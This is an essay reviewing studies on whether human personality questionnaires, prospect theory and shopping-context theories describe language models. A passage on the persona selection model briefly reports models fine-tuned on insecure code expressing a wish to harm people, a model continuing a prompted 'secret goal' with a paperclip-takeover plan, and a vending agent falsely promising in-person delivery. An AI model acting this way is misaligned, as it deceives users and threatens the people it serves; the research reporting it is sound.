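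Sühr and colleagues also examined one item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained $0.60^2$, or 36 percent, of the variation in answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6 percent. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. Comparing people with repeated runs of GPT-4 provides weaker evidence than the comparison across 56 models. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person taking the test a hundred times than like a hundred people taking it, and there is no reason to expect variation in one person's answers to follow the pattern of differences between people.

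Questionnaires can fail invariance tests across human groups too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a survey index of "emancipative values", which concern personal freedom and equality. One analysis found that the index lacks invariance across countries, and its creator, Welzel, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. So a failed test does not by itself show that a questionnaire is useless for AI. But a response bias that accounts for more than 80 percent of the variance is a problem under any reasonable standard.

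Language models do better when they describe someone else. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave 14 models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and had the models predict the students' answers to six others. The larger models reproduced the human correlations between questionnaires but exaggerated their strength. A model can evidently learn how traits correlate in people even if its own answers don't follow that pattern.

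### Test scores and behaviour

If a test is meant to predict what an AI system will do, the most useful check is to compare the system's score with its behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, using standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They paired each questionnaire with a task in which the same attitude might appear. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users with otherwise identical profiles, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

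The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as 150 people did. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, as theory and human data predict. But reversing the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, changed many of the models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28 percent of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 percent on the sexism one.

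The scores also failed to predict behaviour. Their correlations with behaviour on the tasks were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but give more racially unequal housing recommendations, so an analyst who used the questionnaire to choose the least biased model could have chosen one of the most biased.

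Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. Such safeguards could also explain the correlation between sexism and racism scores, since a model trained to reject offensive statements would reject both sexist and racist ones. The study used only one task for each attitude, so the scores might have matched results on other tasks better.

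The mismatch could also arise because human questionnaires cover the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their answers fell into five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same factors appeared when the data was split in half, and answers to the items within each factor agreed closely.

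To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language models rated all 2,500. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways that observers could recognise. But the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average.

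| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Noise in the human ratings explains little of the mismatch between how models describe themselves and how people rate them. A measure's correlation with anything else can be at most the square root of its reliability. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so their correlation with the models' self-descriptions could have been nearly 0.8. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

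Verbosity may be an exception, but with only 25 models, the 95 percent interval for its correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as verbose also wrote barely more words than the others.

On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings and 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who validated the questionnaire using only AI raters would therefore have thought that the responsiveness part worked. The difference comes from a single comparison that only just reached statistical significance, so it needs replication.

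A questionnaire can fail because its concepts don't fit language models, or because what a model writes about itself is a poor guide to what it does. Earlier studies could not separate these two problems, but these results do. Contreras largely removed the first, and most of the gap remained.

### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept with countless possible uses. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good exam questions catch those misunderstandings.

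They define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant string of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

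No person who misinterprets a concept answers every keystone question about it correctly. A language model has potemkin understanding if it answers all of those questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept. Each string it mislabels is called a potemkin, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will give the wrong definition and accept the wrong poems. If every human misunderstanding shows up in the definition like this, asking people for the definition is enough to test their understanding. But a language model might define a haiku correctly and still accept a 5-8-5 poem. The definition would then not be a valid test for that model, and the 5-8-5 poem would be a potemkin.

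If $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that language models can have, a keystone is valid for them when $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for AI only if AI misunderstands in human ways. This goes a little further than their formal result, which shows that the condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary. A model could misunderstand haiku in a way that no person does and still fail the exam. The exam needs only to detect every misunderstanding the model might have. But examiners designed it to detect human misunderstandings, so without evidence about the model's errors there is little reason to expect it to detect all of the model's.

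"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of whether seven models could apply concepts they could define. The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the time at producing an example under given constraints, and equally often at editing one. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept (reported as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the error rate from guessing). In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

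In a second test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged what they had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, the average was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. In a third test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The average here was 0.62, which means the grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31 percent of the time. o3-mini scored 0.66.

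The main weakness of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is that they didn't give people the same tasks. They list examples of errors they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might fail to spot it in a Reddit post. The framework also counts every error as a misunderstanding, though someone who knows the rule for haiku can still miscount syllables. Without a human error rate, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is peculiar to AI. The models' error rates also don't describe current systems, because all the models tested have since been replaced. The logical argument still applies to newer models, because it depends on which errors a model can make, not how many.

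### How people generalise from one answer to the next

People also draw such conclusions without a formal exam when they see an AI system answer one question well and trust it with another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), a forerunner of this research, reported that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan named this pattern of inference the human generalisation function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, a person's belief that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly once the person has seen its answer to question $x'$.

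A model that can answer more questions can still be wrong more often in use if people misjudge where it works. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user trusts it only with arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem and trusts it with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model is right every time it is used, and the second is right only two-thirds of the time.

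Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people update their beliefs, using questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's beliefs did not change. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict these updates and used its predictions to score eight language models. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who trust a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, but lowest (0.379) for users who require 99 percent confidence. This reversal is slight, because the best model at that level, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392. It also depends on predicted rather than measured beliefs.

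In a small additional study, respondents judged other people's abilities more accurately than those of language models. The study covered only chemistry and logic questions and had 15 human test-takers.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), a later experimental study of why people misjudge AI, reports that people assume what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They therefore infer too much when an AI fails a task that people find easy, and may reject a system that performs well overall.

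He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, extended this from ability to economic choice. Their subjects made decisions about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Subjects also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. An analyst's sense that a model of human behaviour suits an AI system may come from the same habit, so it is weak evidence that the model will work.

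People are slow to correct their beliefs about an AI's accuracy through experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. When their estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational, but some of it is reasonable if people have grounds to think the abilities are related.

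### Adapting human tests or replacing them

Jung and colleagues favour adapting human tests. Psychologists have spent decades working out what sexism or morality consists of, and a new test can use that theory while replacing agree-or-disagree items with realistic open-ended tasks. Jung and colleagues also cite some evidence for the original questionnaires. In a study by Serapio-García and others, a personality test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. But those researchers created their "sample" by telling each model to play various characters, and the result may depend on the characters they chose.

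Sühr and colleagues want to replace human tests with ones designed for AI. Anxiety may not be a meaningful trait in a language model, and the traits that do distinguish models may have no human equivalent. AI researchers can also do things that psychologists can't, such as retraining a model on different data and testing it again, or repeating a test without the model remembering it.

Calibrating a test for language models requires a sample from a defined population, and nobody has settled whether one model counts as an individual or a population. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few originals, so they are not all independent cases. Developers may also release new models faster than researchers can calibrate a test on the old ones.

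*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) takes an approach between the two. It keeps the human questionnaires, which can sometimes distinguish between models, but derives its dimensions from the models' own answers. Contreras's results suggest that this would not be enough to predict behaviour, since even dimensions found in models' answers to purpose-built items mostly failed to predict it.

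Whether to adapt a human test or use one designed for AI depends on the comparison the analyst wants to make. To say that a program is more cautious than people, the analyst needs a measure that works the same way in both, so an adapted human test is the natural starting point. Predicting which of several programs will be most cautious requires no human comparison, and a test designed for AI avoids many of the problems above. In both cases the analyst has to check the scores against behaviour. Numbers estimated from choices also need checking, since a loss aversion coefficient means little if it changes when the order of the options is reversed.

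## Human theories of choice fitted to language models

Researchers can also give a language model gambles or shopping decisions and fit a theory of human choice to what it picks. This avoids relying on what the model writes about itself. Some argue that systems trained on human text will pick up human habits of choice, while others argue that AI will fit textbook rationality better than people do.

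### Two rival predictions

The inheritance argument holds that language models acquire human attitudes to risk through training. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, argues that people handle risk with rules of thumb, that everyday language contains those rules, and that a system which learns the language acquires them. For example, the proverb about a bird in the hand favours caution when people are ahead, while "desperate times call for desperate measures" favours risk when they are behind. Prospect theory similarly predicts that people take more risks over losses than over gains. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes that human feedback during later training also passes on people's attitudes to risk.

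In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how inheritance might work. They propose that a model trained to predict text learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what a character does next requires some account of what the character wants. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. This would explain why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer.

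The persona selection account would also explain why models fine-tuned to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts had asked for insecure code. Writing such code unasked suggests a malicious character, while writing it on request suggests an obedient one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. Anthropic's short summary of the idea, *The persona selection model*, accepts that developers also deliberately train models to behave in some human-like ways.

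The inheritance argument works only if human text contains the pattern of choice, the model follows that pattern when it chooses and not only when it describes people choosing, and later training leaves the pattern intact. But human text contains many patterns, including the expected-payoff calculations in economics textbooks and the behaviour of robots in stories. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with words about a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover. A model that calculated every expected payoff could also be imitating something people wrote. The argument therefore rules out almost nothing unless its proponents say in advance which pattern a model will inherit.

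Parkes and Wellman reason from how AI researchers design systems. A designer states an objective, and the system looks for the action that best achieves it, given what it knows. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes called rationality "a shared construct between AI and economics". Their prediction assumes that the system has a definite objective, can work out which option serves it best, and picks that option. A route planner meets these conditions. Developers instead train language models to predict text and then to produce answers that score well, and it isn't obvious that either kind of training leads a model to maximise the payoff of a gamble.

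### Twenty models and 360 people

The two predictions differ only for choices where people fail to maximise expected payoff. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles similar to classic ones that produce such failures. The last two columns of the table show what an expected-payoff maximiser would choose and what prospect theory predicts with the 1992 median parameters.

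| Option A | Option B | Maximiser's choice | Prospect theory's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A (33 against 32.64) | A |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | A (4,000 against 3,500) | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B (0.80 against 0.70) | A |

Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains. Under both rules, all three choices reverse in the loss version. For example, a maximiser that prefers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 3,500 will prefer a sure loss of 3,500 to an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000.

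Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and asked for a one-sentence explanation, a mathematical one or none. In some versions they replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered each of the 324 questions ten times. They then measured the correlation between two choosers' choice rates across the questions, where 1 means the rates rose and fell together perfectly.

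The frontier reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-payoff maximiser. The other frontier models, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, had correlations below 0.5 with it. Of the frontier models, Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model, correlated most with people, at 0.42. People's correlation with the maximiser was only 0.14.

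The rational prediction therefore fit reasoning models well, and the inheritance argument fit both groups poorly. But the comparison with people is stricter than it looks, because it compares repeated runs of one model with the pooled choices of 360 people. One person's choices would also correlate imperfectly with the pool, and unless we know how imperfectly, we can't say how far a score of 0.42 is from a typical person's.

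Many of the conversational models' departures from rationality were also unlike people's. Swapping the order of the options strongly affected the models' choices but had much less effect on people's. The models also reversed their choices less consistently than people did when gains became losses. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters and maximising both predict a complete reversal for these gambles, so the inconsistency is evidence against both theories.

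Replacing the probabilities with past payoffs made every frontier model's choices less like the maximiser's and more like people's. The change was large for conversational models and moderate for reasoning models. People, however, chose more like the maximiser. At least for the reasoning models, the closer match probably came from the change in people's choices. An analyst who saw only the higher correlation might have concluded that past payoffs make the models choose in a more human way.

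### The role of mathematical training

Ge and colleagues looked for the cause of the split by comparing conversational and reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. In each case, the version trained for mathematical reasoning chose more like the maximiser. Larger models tended to be closer than smaller ones to both the maximiser and people, so size alone did not produce the split.

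Olmo's developers also released versions from successive stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages train it on preferences between answers and reward it for answers that pass an automatic check. The two kinds of Olmo model already differed after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages had no systematic effect.

The conversational Olmo model started from the reasoning version. After the reasoning version's supervised fine-tuning, a simple model of choice predicted its answers to the stated gambles almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00. After further fine-tuning for conversation, the correlation was 0.80. So a language model can learn to maximise in one round of training and partly lose that tendency in the next.

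These comparisons do not separate the effect of learning to calculate from that of having the chance to calculate before answering. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. Conversational models asked for a mathematical explanation were told to give their choice first, so their calculation may have come too late to affect it. That might be why they were often less rational when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a one-sentence explanation. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test asking for the explanation first.

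### When a good fit gives the wrong parameters

Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices. Their standard version adds a decisiveness parameter, $\beta$, to the theory's curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting. If $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are the values of the two options, then

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(A)-u(B))}}.$$

A chooser with a low $\beta$ picks almost at random, and one with a high $\beta$ almost always picks the option with the higher value. The fitting procedure kept every parameter between 0.01 and 1,000. These are some of the results for stated probabilities.

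| Chooser | Curvature | Loss aversion | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.92 | 3.89 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 150 |
| People | 0.04 | 66 | 0.49 |

Taken literally, the fitted values imply that GPT-5.1 gives a loss a thousand times the weight of an equal gain, and that GPT-4.1 gives it a hundredth of the weight. Neither conclusion is justified, because the outcomes in each question were either all gains or all losses, so no question set a possible gain against a possible loss the way the 150-or-100 gamble does. When every outcome is a loss, loss aversion multiplies the value of both options by the same factor.

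Take the choice between a sure loss of 3,500 and an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000. Suppose the chooser has no curvature or probability distortion, and measure payoffs as a fraction of 5,000. The expected losses are 0.7 and 0.8, so the probability of choosing the sure loss is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1\,\beta\lambda}}.$$

Only the product of decisiveness ($\beta$) and loss aversion matters. Decisiveness of 30 with loss aversion of 1 gives 95 percent, and so does decisiveness of 10 with loss aversion of 3. The questions about gains provide separate evidence on decisiveness, but that doesn't help much when the chooser is almost perfectly consistent. With $\beta$ at 1,000, the formula gives practically 100 percent whether loss aversion is 0.57 or 1,000.

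The human estimates are just as odd. With a curvature of 0.04, winning 5,000 is worth only about 17 percent more than winning 100. Ge and colleagues therefore preferred another version of the theory, which drops loss aversion and lets decisiveness differ between gains and losses. Fitted to the same answers, it gives people an unremarkable curvature of 0.87 but a decisiveness over losses of 0.01, which means they choose between losses practically at random. Its average squared error is 0.004, the same as that of the first version, which makes people extraordinarily loss averse.

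Even the preferred version gives GPT-5.1 a curvature of 0.87 with a published 95 percent interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes it. This is probably because very different parameters imply the same choices. An agent with a curvature of 0.87 and a probability-weighting parameter of 0.81 would choose the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs. So would an agent with values of 1.33 and 1.16, or a true maximiser, for which both parameters equal 1. An analyst could therefore describe the same model as mildly risk averse or as risk seeking, depending on where the fitting procedure stopped.

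Ge and colleagues advise readers to interpret the fitted parameters cautiously. The split between reasoning and conversational models is visible in the choices themselves, so it does not depend on these parameters. But anyone who used the table's loss aversion of 1,000 to predict whether GPT-5.1 would accept the 150-or-100 gamble would predict refusal with near certainty, even though the data contain no such trade-off.

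### Why one study found prospect theory and another did not

Payne reported that prospect theory "emerges" in language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked a different question in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* and found that the theory does not describe the models reliably. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*.

Payne wrote stories in which a model had to choose between a safe option (half a point for certain), a moderately risky one (an even chance of one point) and a very risky one (a one-in-four chance of two points). Each option had an expected value of half a point. Each story had two versions, one describing an opportunity and the other a threat. Five models made these choices 25 times per version. The table gives the share of safe choices in the English-language stories.

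| Story | Safe choices when gaining | Safe choices when losing |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The models took more risk over losses in the first three stories, as prospect theory predicts. Framing had little overall effect in the merger and trade stories, and its effect reversed for every model in the career story. Payne concludes that the models have learned different habits for different topics, and cites evidence that framing effects in people also vary by topic. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that prospect theory "emerges" hard to test, since a reversal also counts as something learned from language.

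The championship result, the largest by far, has a simpler explanation, which is that the gain and loss versions describe different situations as well as using different words. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points, so preventing another half point is useless. Someone who cares only about winning would play safe in the first case and attack in the second, without any special attitude to losses. This resembles the case of the firm that needed 140 dollars by tonight.

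Choices in Payne's stories also cannot be evidence against expected-payoff maximisation, because all the options have the same expected value and a maximiser may choose any of them. This helps explain why Payne found no systematic difference between reasoning models and others, whereas Ge and colleagues found a large one with gambles in which calculating expected payoffs determines the choice. The reasoning model o3 calculated the expected values in about 85 percent of the military cases and still took more risk when losing.

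When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, the framing effect disappeared. GPT-4o called the options equally good in 98 percent of cases and o3 in 100 percent, and when forced to choose, both always took the safe option. However, in its written solutions o3 treats the value of an outcome as proportional to its points, apparently because the problem defined it that way. If so, calling the options equal was correct algebra and shows little about the model's own attitude to risk. The preference for the safe option in the forced choice is more informative, because the calculation did not require it.

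Wang and colleagues put prospect theory to a harder test by giving seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established experiment and asking about each pair 256 times. They checked whether one set of parameters could predict each model's choices. They called a fit reliable if the predicted choice rates were off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and the theory improved on random guessing by a set amount. Five models passed, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both criteria.

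Models that passed were not necessarily human-like. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest average error, under 5 percentage points, but its fitted loss aversion was at the lower limit of 0.01. GPT-5 Mini's was 4, and the human study that supplied the lotteries had found 2.63. The lotteries included a series designed to measure loss aversion, so the extreme value for Qwen2.5-7B doesn't have the same explanation as those in the study by Ge and colleagues.

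Wang and colleagues then replaced numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". To estimate the probability a model attached to a phrase, they had it choose between a prize with a stated probability and the same prize with the phrase, and looked for the probability at which it chose each equally often. They used these values to match the new lotteries to the old ones as closely as the phrases allowed. For most models, curvature stayed fairly stable but loss aversion and probability weighting shifted, with larger changes in smaller models. The study had no matched human group, so it is unclear whether people's results would have changed less.

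Both studies found that wording matters. Payne found that models sometimes take more risk when losing. Wang and colleagues found that fixed parameters often fail to describe a model across different wordings. A model can easily take more risk when losing and still need different parameters for different wordings. The studies also treated calculation differently. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. They wanted quick, intuitive answers like those of human subjects, but the results may not predict how the same models choose when they are free to calculate.

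A more recent study, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), also found strong effects of wording. It described the same risky choices in terms of what would be saved or lost, and the six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. The gap shrank in every model that could first read two cards with more information. Part of the reduction may come from a change in the prompt's format, and most of the cards counted against the risky option, so more information does not necessarily remove the effect.

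Models also differ from one another in lasting ways. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had frontier models make risky choices while interacting with copies of themselves and with other models. Each model had a style, somewhere between conservative and aggressive, that mostly persisted when its opponents changed. Parameters fitted to one language model therefore may not carry over to another, even though both learned from human text.

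### Context effects in shopping

A theory can also say what happens between the question and the choice, and researchers can test that part separately. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, did this with a recent theory of how context affects people's purchases. According to the theory, a shopper first matches the situation to a familiar category, such as buying a treat or replacing a household item. The category then determines how much attention the shopper pays to quality and price. If the premium product is better by $\Delta q$ and dearer by $\Delta p$, the shopper buys it when

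$$\alpha_Q\,\Delta q - \alpha_P\,\Delta p > 0.$$

Thinking of the purchase as a treat should raise the weight on quality, $\alpha_Q$, relative to the weight on price, $\alpha_P$.

A single choice cannot show whether the idea of a treat changed a shopper's weights or added a fixed bonus. In an invented example, a fancy jam costs 4 dollars more than a standard one and scores 20 points higher on quality. For a practical purchase, the weights are 0.1 on quality and 1 on price, so the fancy jam's total is $2 - 4 = -2$ and the shopper buys the standard jam. When the jam is a treat, one shopper changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.5, which gives $4 - 2 = +2$. Another keeps the old weights and adds a bonus of 4 to anything fancy, which also gives +2. Both buy the fancy jam, but their choices could differ if the quality gap changed.

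| Purchase | Quality gap of 20 | Quality gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Standard (−2) | Standard (−3.5) |
| Treat, with new weights | Fancy (+2) | Standard (−1) |
| Treat, with a fixed bonus | Fancy (+2) | Fancy (+0.5) |

Sun and colleagues varied prices and quality for this reason. They used 100 products, such as chef's knives and fishing reels, each in five grades, and asked 12 models to choose between neighbouring grades. In some questions the shopper first mentioned a context, such as paying with a birthday gift card rather than from a current account, or buying a reward rather than making an ordinary purchase. Together with changes in price and description, these variations produced about 140,000 trials.

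Every model chose the premium product more often in the treat-like contexts, on average more than twice as often. The idea of a reward raised the rate of premium choices the most, by 248 percent, and the gift card raised it the least, by 36 percent. An analyst who looked only at the choices would conclude that the human theory transfers well.

The test of the weights had a different result. It covered ten models, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not provide the necessary probabilities. Sensitivity to price fell and sensitivity to quality rose, as the theory predicts, in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and context. In 12 percent, both changes were the opposite of those predicted, and in 62 percent only one was as predicted. The 26 percent is close to the 25 percent expected by chance if each change were equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the other.

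Still, all ten models were more likely to buy the premium product when it was cheaper or better, so they were not choosing at random. Doubling its relative price reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised them by 44.

The models' behaviour also fitted the theory's first step, the choice of a category. After eight example questions with treat-like contexts, the models chose the premium product in a neutral question 74 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent after eight with practical contexts. Context mattered less for products with an obvious category, such as dish soap, and less when the model had a clear preference without any context. A fixed bonus like the one in the jam example would not easily explain that last pattern. So the models probably use neither the mechanism in the human theory nor the simplest alternative to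 it.

Letting four Qwen 3 models reason first did not reduce these context effects, and in two it increased them. This seems to conflict with the gambling results, where reasoning models were much less affected by presentation. But a model can calculate the answer to a gamble with stated payoffs, while the choice between two knives depends on what the shopper wants. Larger models were less sensitive to context in one family and more sensitive in another.

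The questions ended by asking which option the shopper should choose, so the model was giving advice. A shopper who mentions having earned a reward may be revealing a wish for something better. Recommending the premium knife could then be good service, whereas the same shift toward the premium option might count as a bias in a person buying for themselves. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that models infer the user's preferences from the context. If that is right, a theory of how buyers weigh price and quality may be the wrong kind for a model that advises them.

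### Matching choices and matching mechanisms

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models decide by a different mechanism from people. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the models do not follow the whole mechanism this theory attributes to people. They took their predictions from the theory and earlier human studies, and did not give people the same 140,000 questions. People might not change both weights as predicted in every context either, so the conclusion depends on how accurately the theory describes them.

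Two choosers can make the same choices for different reasons, as Becker's random consumers and the two jam buyers do, so matching choices don't show that they use the same mechanism. How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict. A formula that fits past choices is enough to predict how a gift card will affect the same model's next thousand purchases of similar products. But to predict the effect of a price rise outside the tested range, the analyst needs to know whether context changes the model's sensitivity to price. The human theory would get this wrong for many of these models, even though it correctly predicts that they buy more premium products as treats.

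A match is also less informative in language models than in most other target agents, because a model may have learned the result from its training text. Both Payne and Ge et al. wrote new scenarios and gambles to prevent models from recalling published experiments. This makes memorisation less likely, but a model can still reproduce broader patterns from human text. Varying the prices and the quality, as Sun et al. did, is a better test, because the relationships it tests are less likely to appear directly in the training text.

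The difference also affects predictions about whole markets. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research on AI agents that shop for people and finds that the models' behaviour ranges from human biases to more rational choices. It also cites early evidence that the agents' choices vary less than people's, that agents can concentrate demand on a few products, and that a model update can shift market shares substantially.

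Suppose 100 people each have a limit on what they will pay for a product, and the limits are spread evenly between 50 and 150 dollars. Raising the price from 95 to 105 dollars reduces the number of buyers from 55 to 45. Now suppose all 100 delegate the purchase to copies of one agent, which will pay up to 100 dollars, the average of the human limits. The same price rise reduces the number of buyers from 100 to none. Demand still falls when the price rises, but a seller who predicted the drop from data on human buyers would underestimate it by a factor of ten. Agents that learned their users' individual limits would restore the spread. But Reusens and colleagues note that agents have to infer those limits from prompts and past behaviour, and that models instructed to follow uncommon preferences often fail to do so.

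## Human models of learning and strategy tested on AI players

Most of the choices described so far were one-off decisions. In a repeated game, a player also learns from earlier rounds and tries to predict what an opponent will do next. Behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games, has models of both learning and prediction. Researchers have recently tested such models on AI systems that play rock-paper-scissors, draw cards and set prices.

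### Two models built for human players

Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published experience-weighted attraction in 1999. A player gives each possible move a score, called its attraction, and updates the scores after every round. In a simplified form, the update is

$$A_j(t) = \phi\,A_j(t-1) + \big[\delta + (1-\delta)\,I_j(t)\big]\,\pi_j(t).$$

Here $A_j$ is the attraction of move $j$, and $\phi$ is the share of the old attraction that the player carries over. The payoff $\pi_j$ is what the move earned or would have earned, and $I_j$ is 1 if the player chose the move and 0 otherwise. The payoff counts in full for the move the player made and with weight $\delta$ for each move it passed up. The full model also includes a running count of experience, which can make later rounds matter less. The player chooses moves with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta A_j}$, where $\beta$ is decisiveness.

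Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 3, a tie 0 and a loss −1. All attractions start at zero, $\beta$ is 1, and the player's rock loses to paper. If $\delta$ is 0, the player learns only that rock lost, and has a 42 percent chance of playing scissors next. If $\delta$ is 1, it also learns that scissors would have scored 3, and the chance rises to 94 percent. A player with $\delta$ at 0 learns by reinforcement, repeating moves that have scored well, while a player with $\delta$ at 1 behaves like someone who predicts the opponent's next move from its past moves and picks the best reply.

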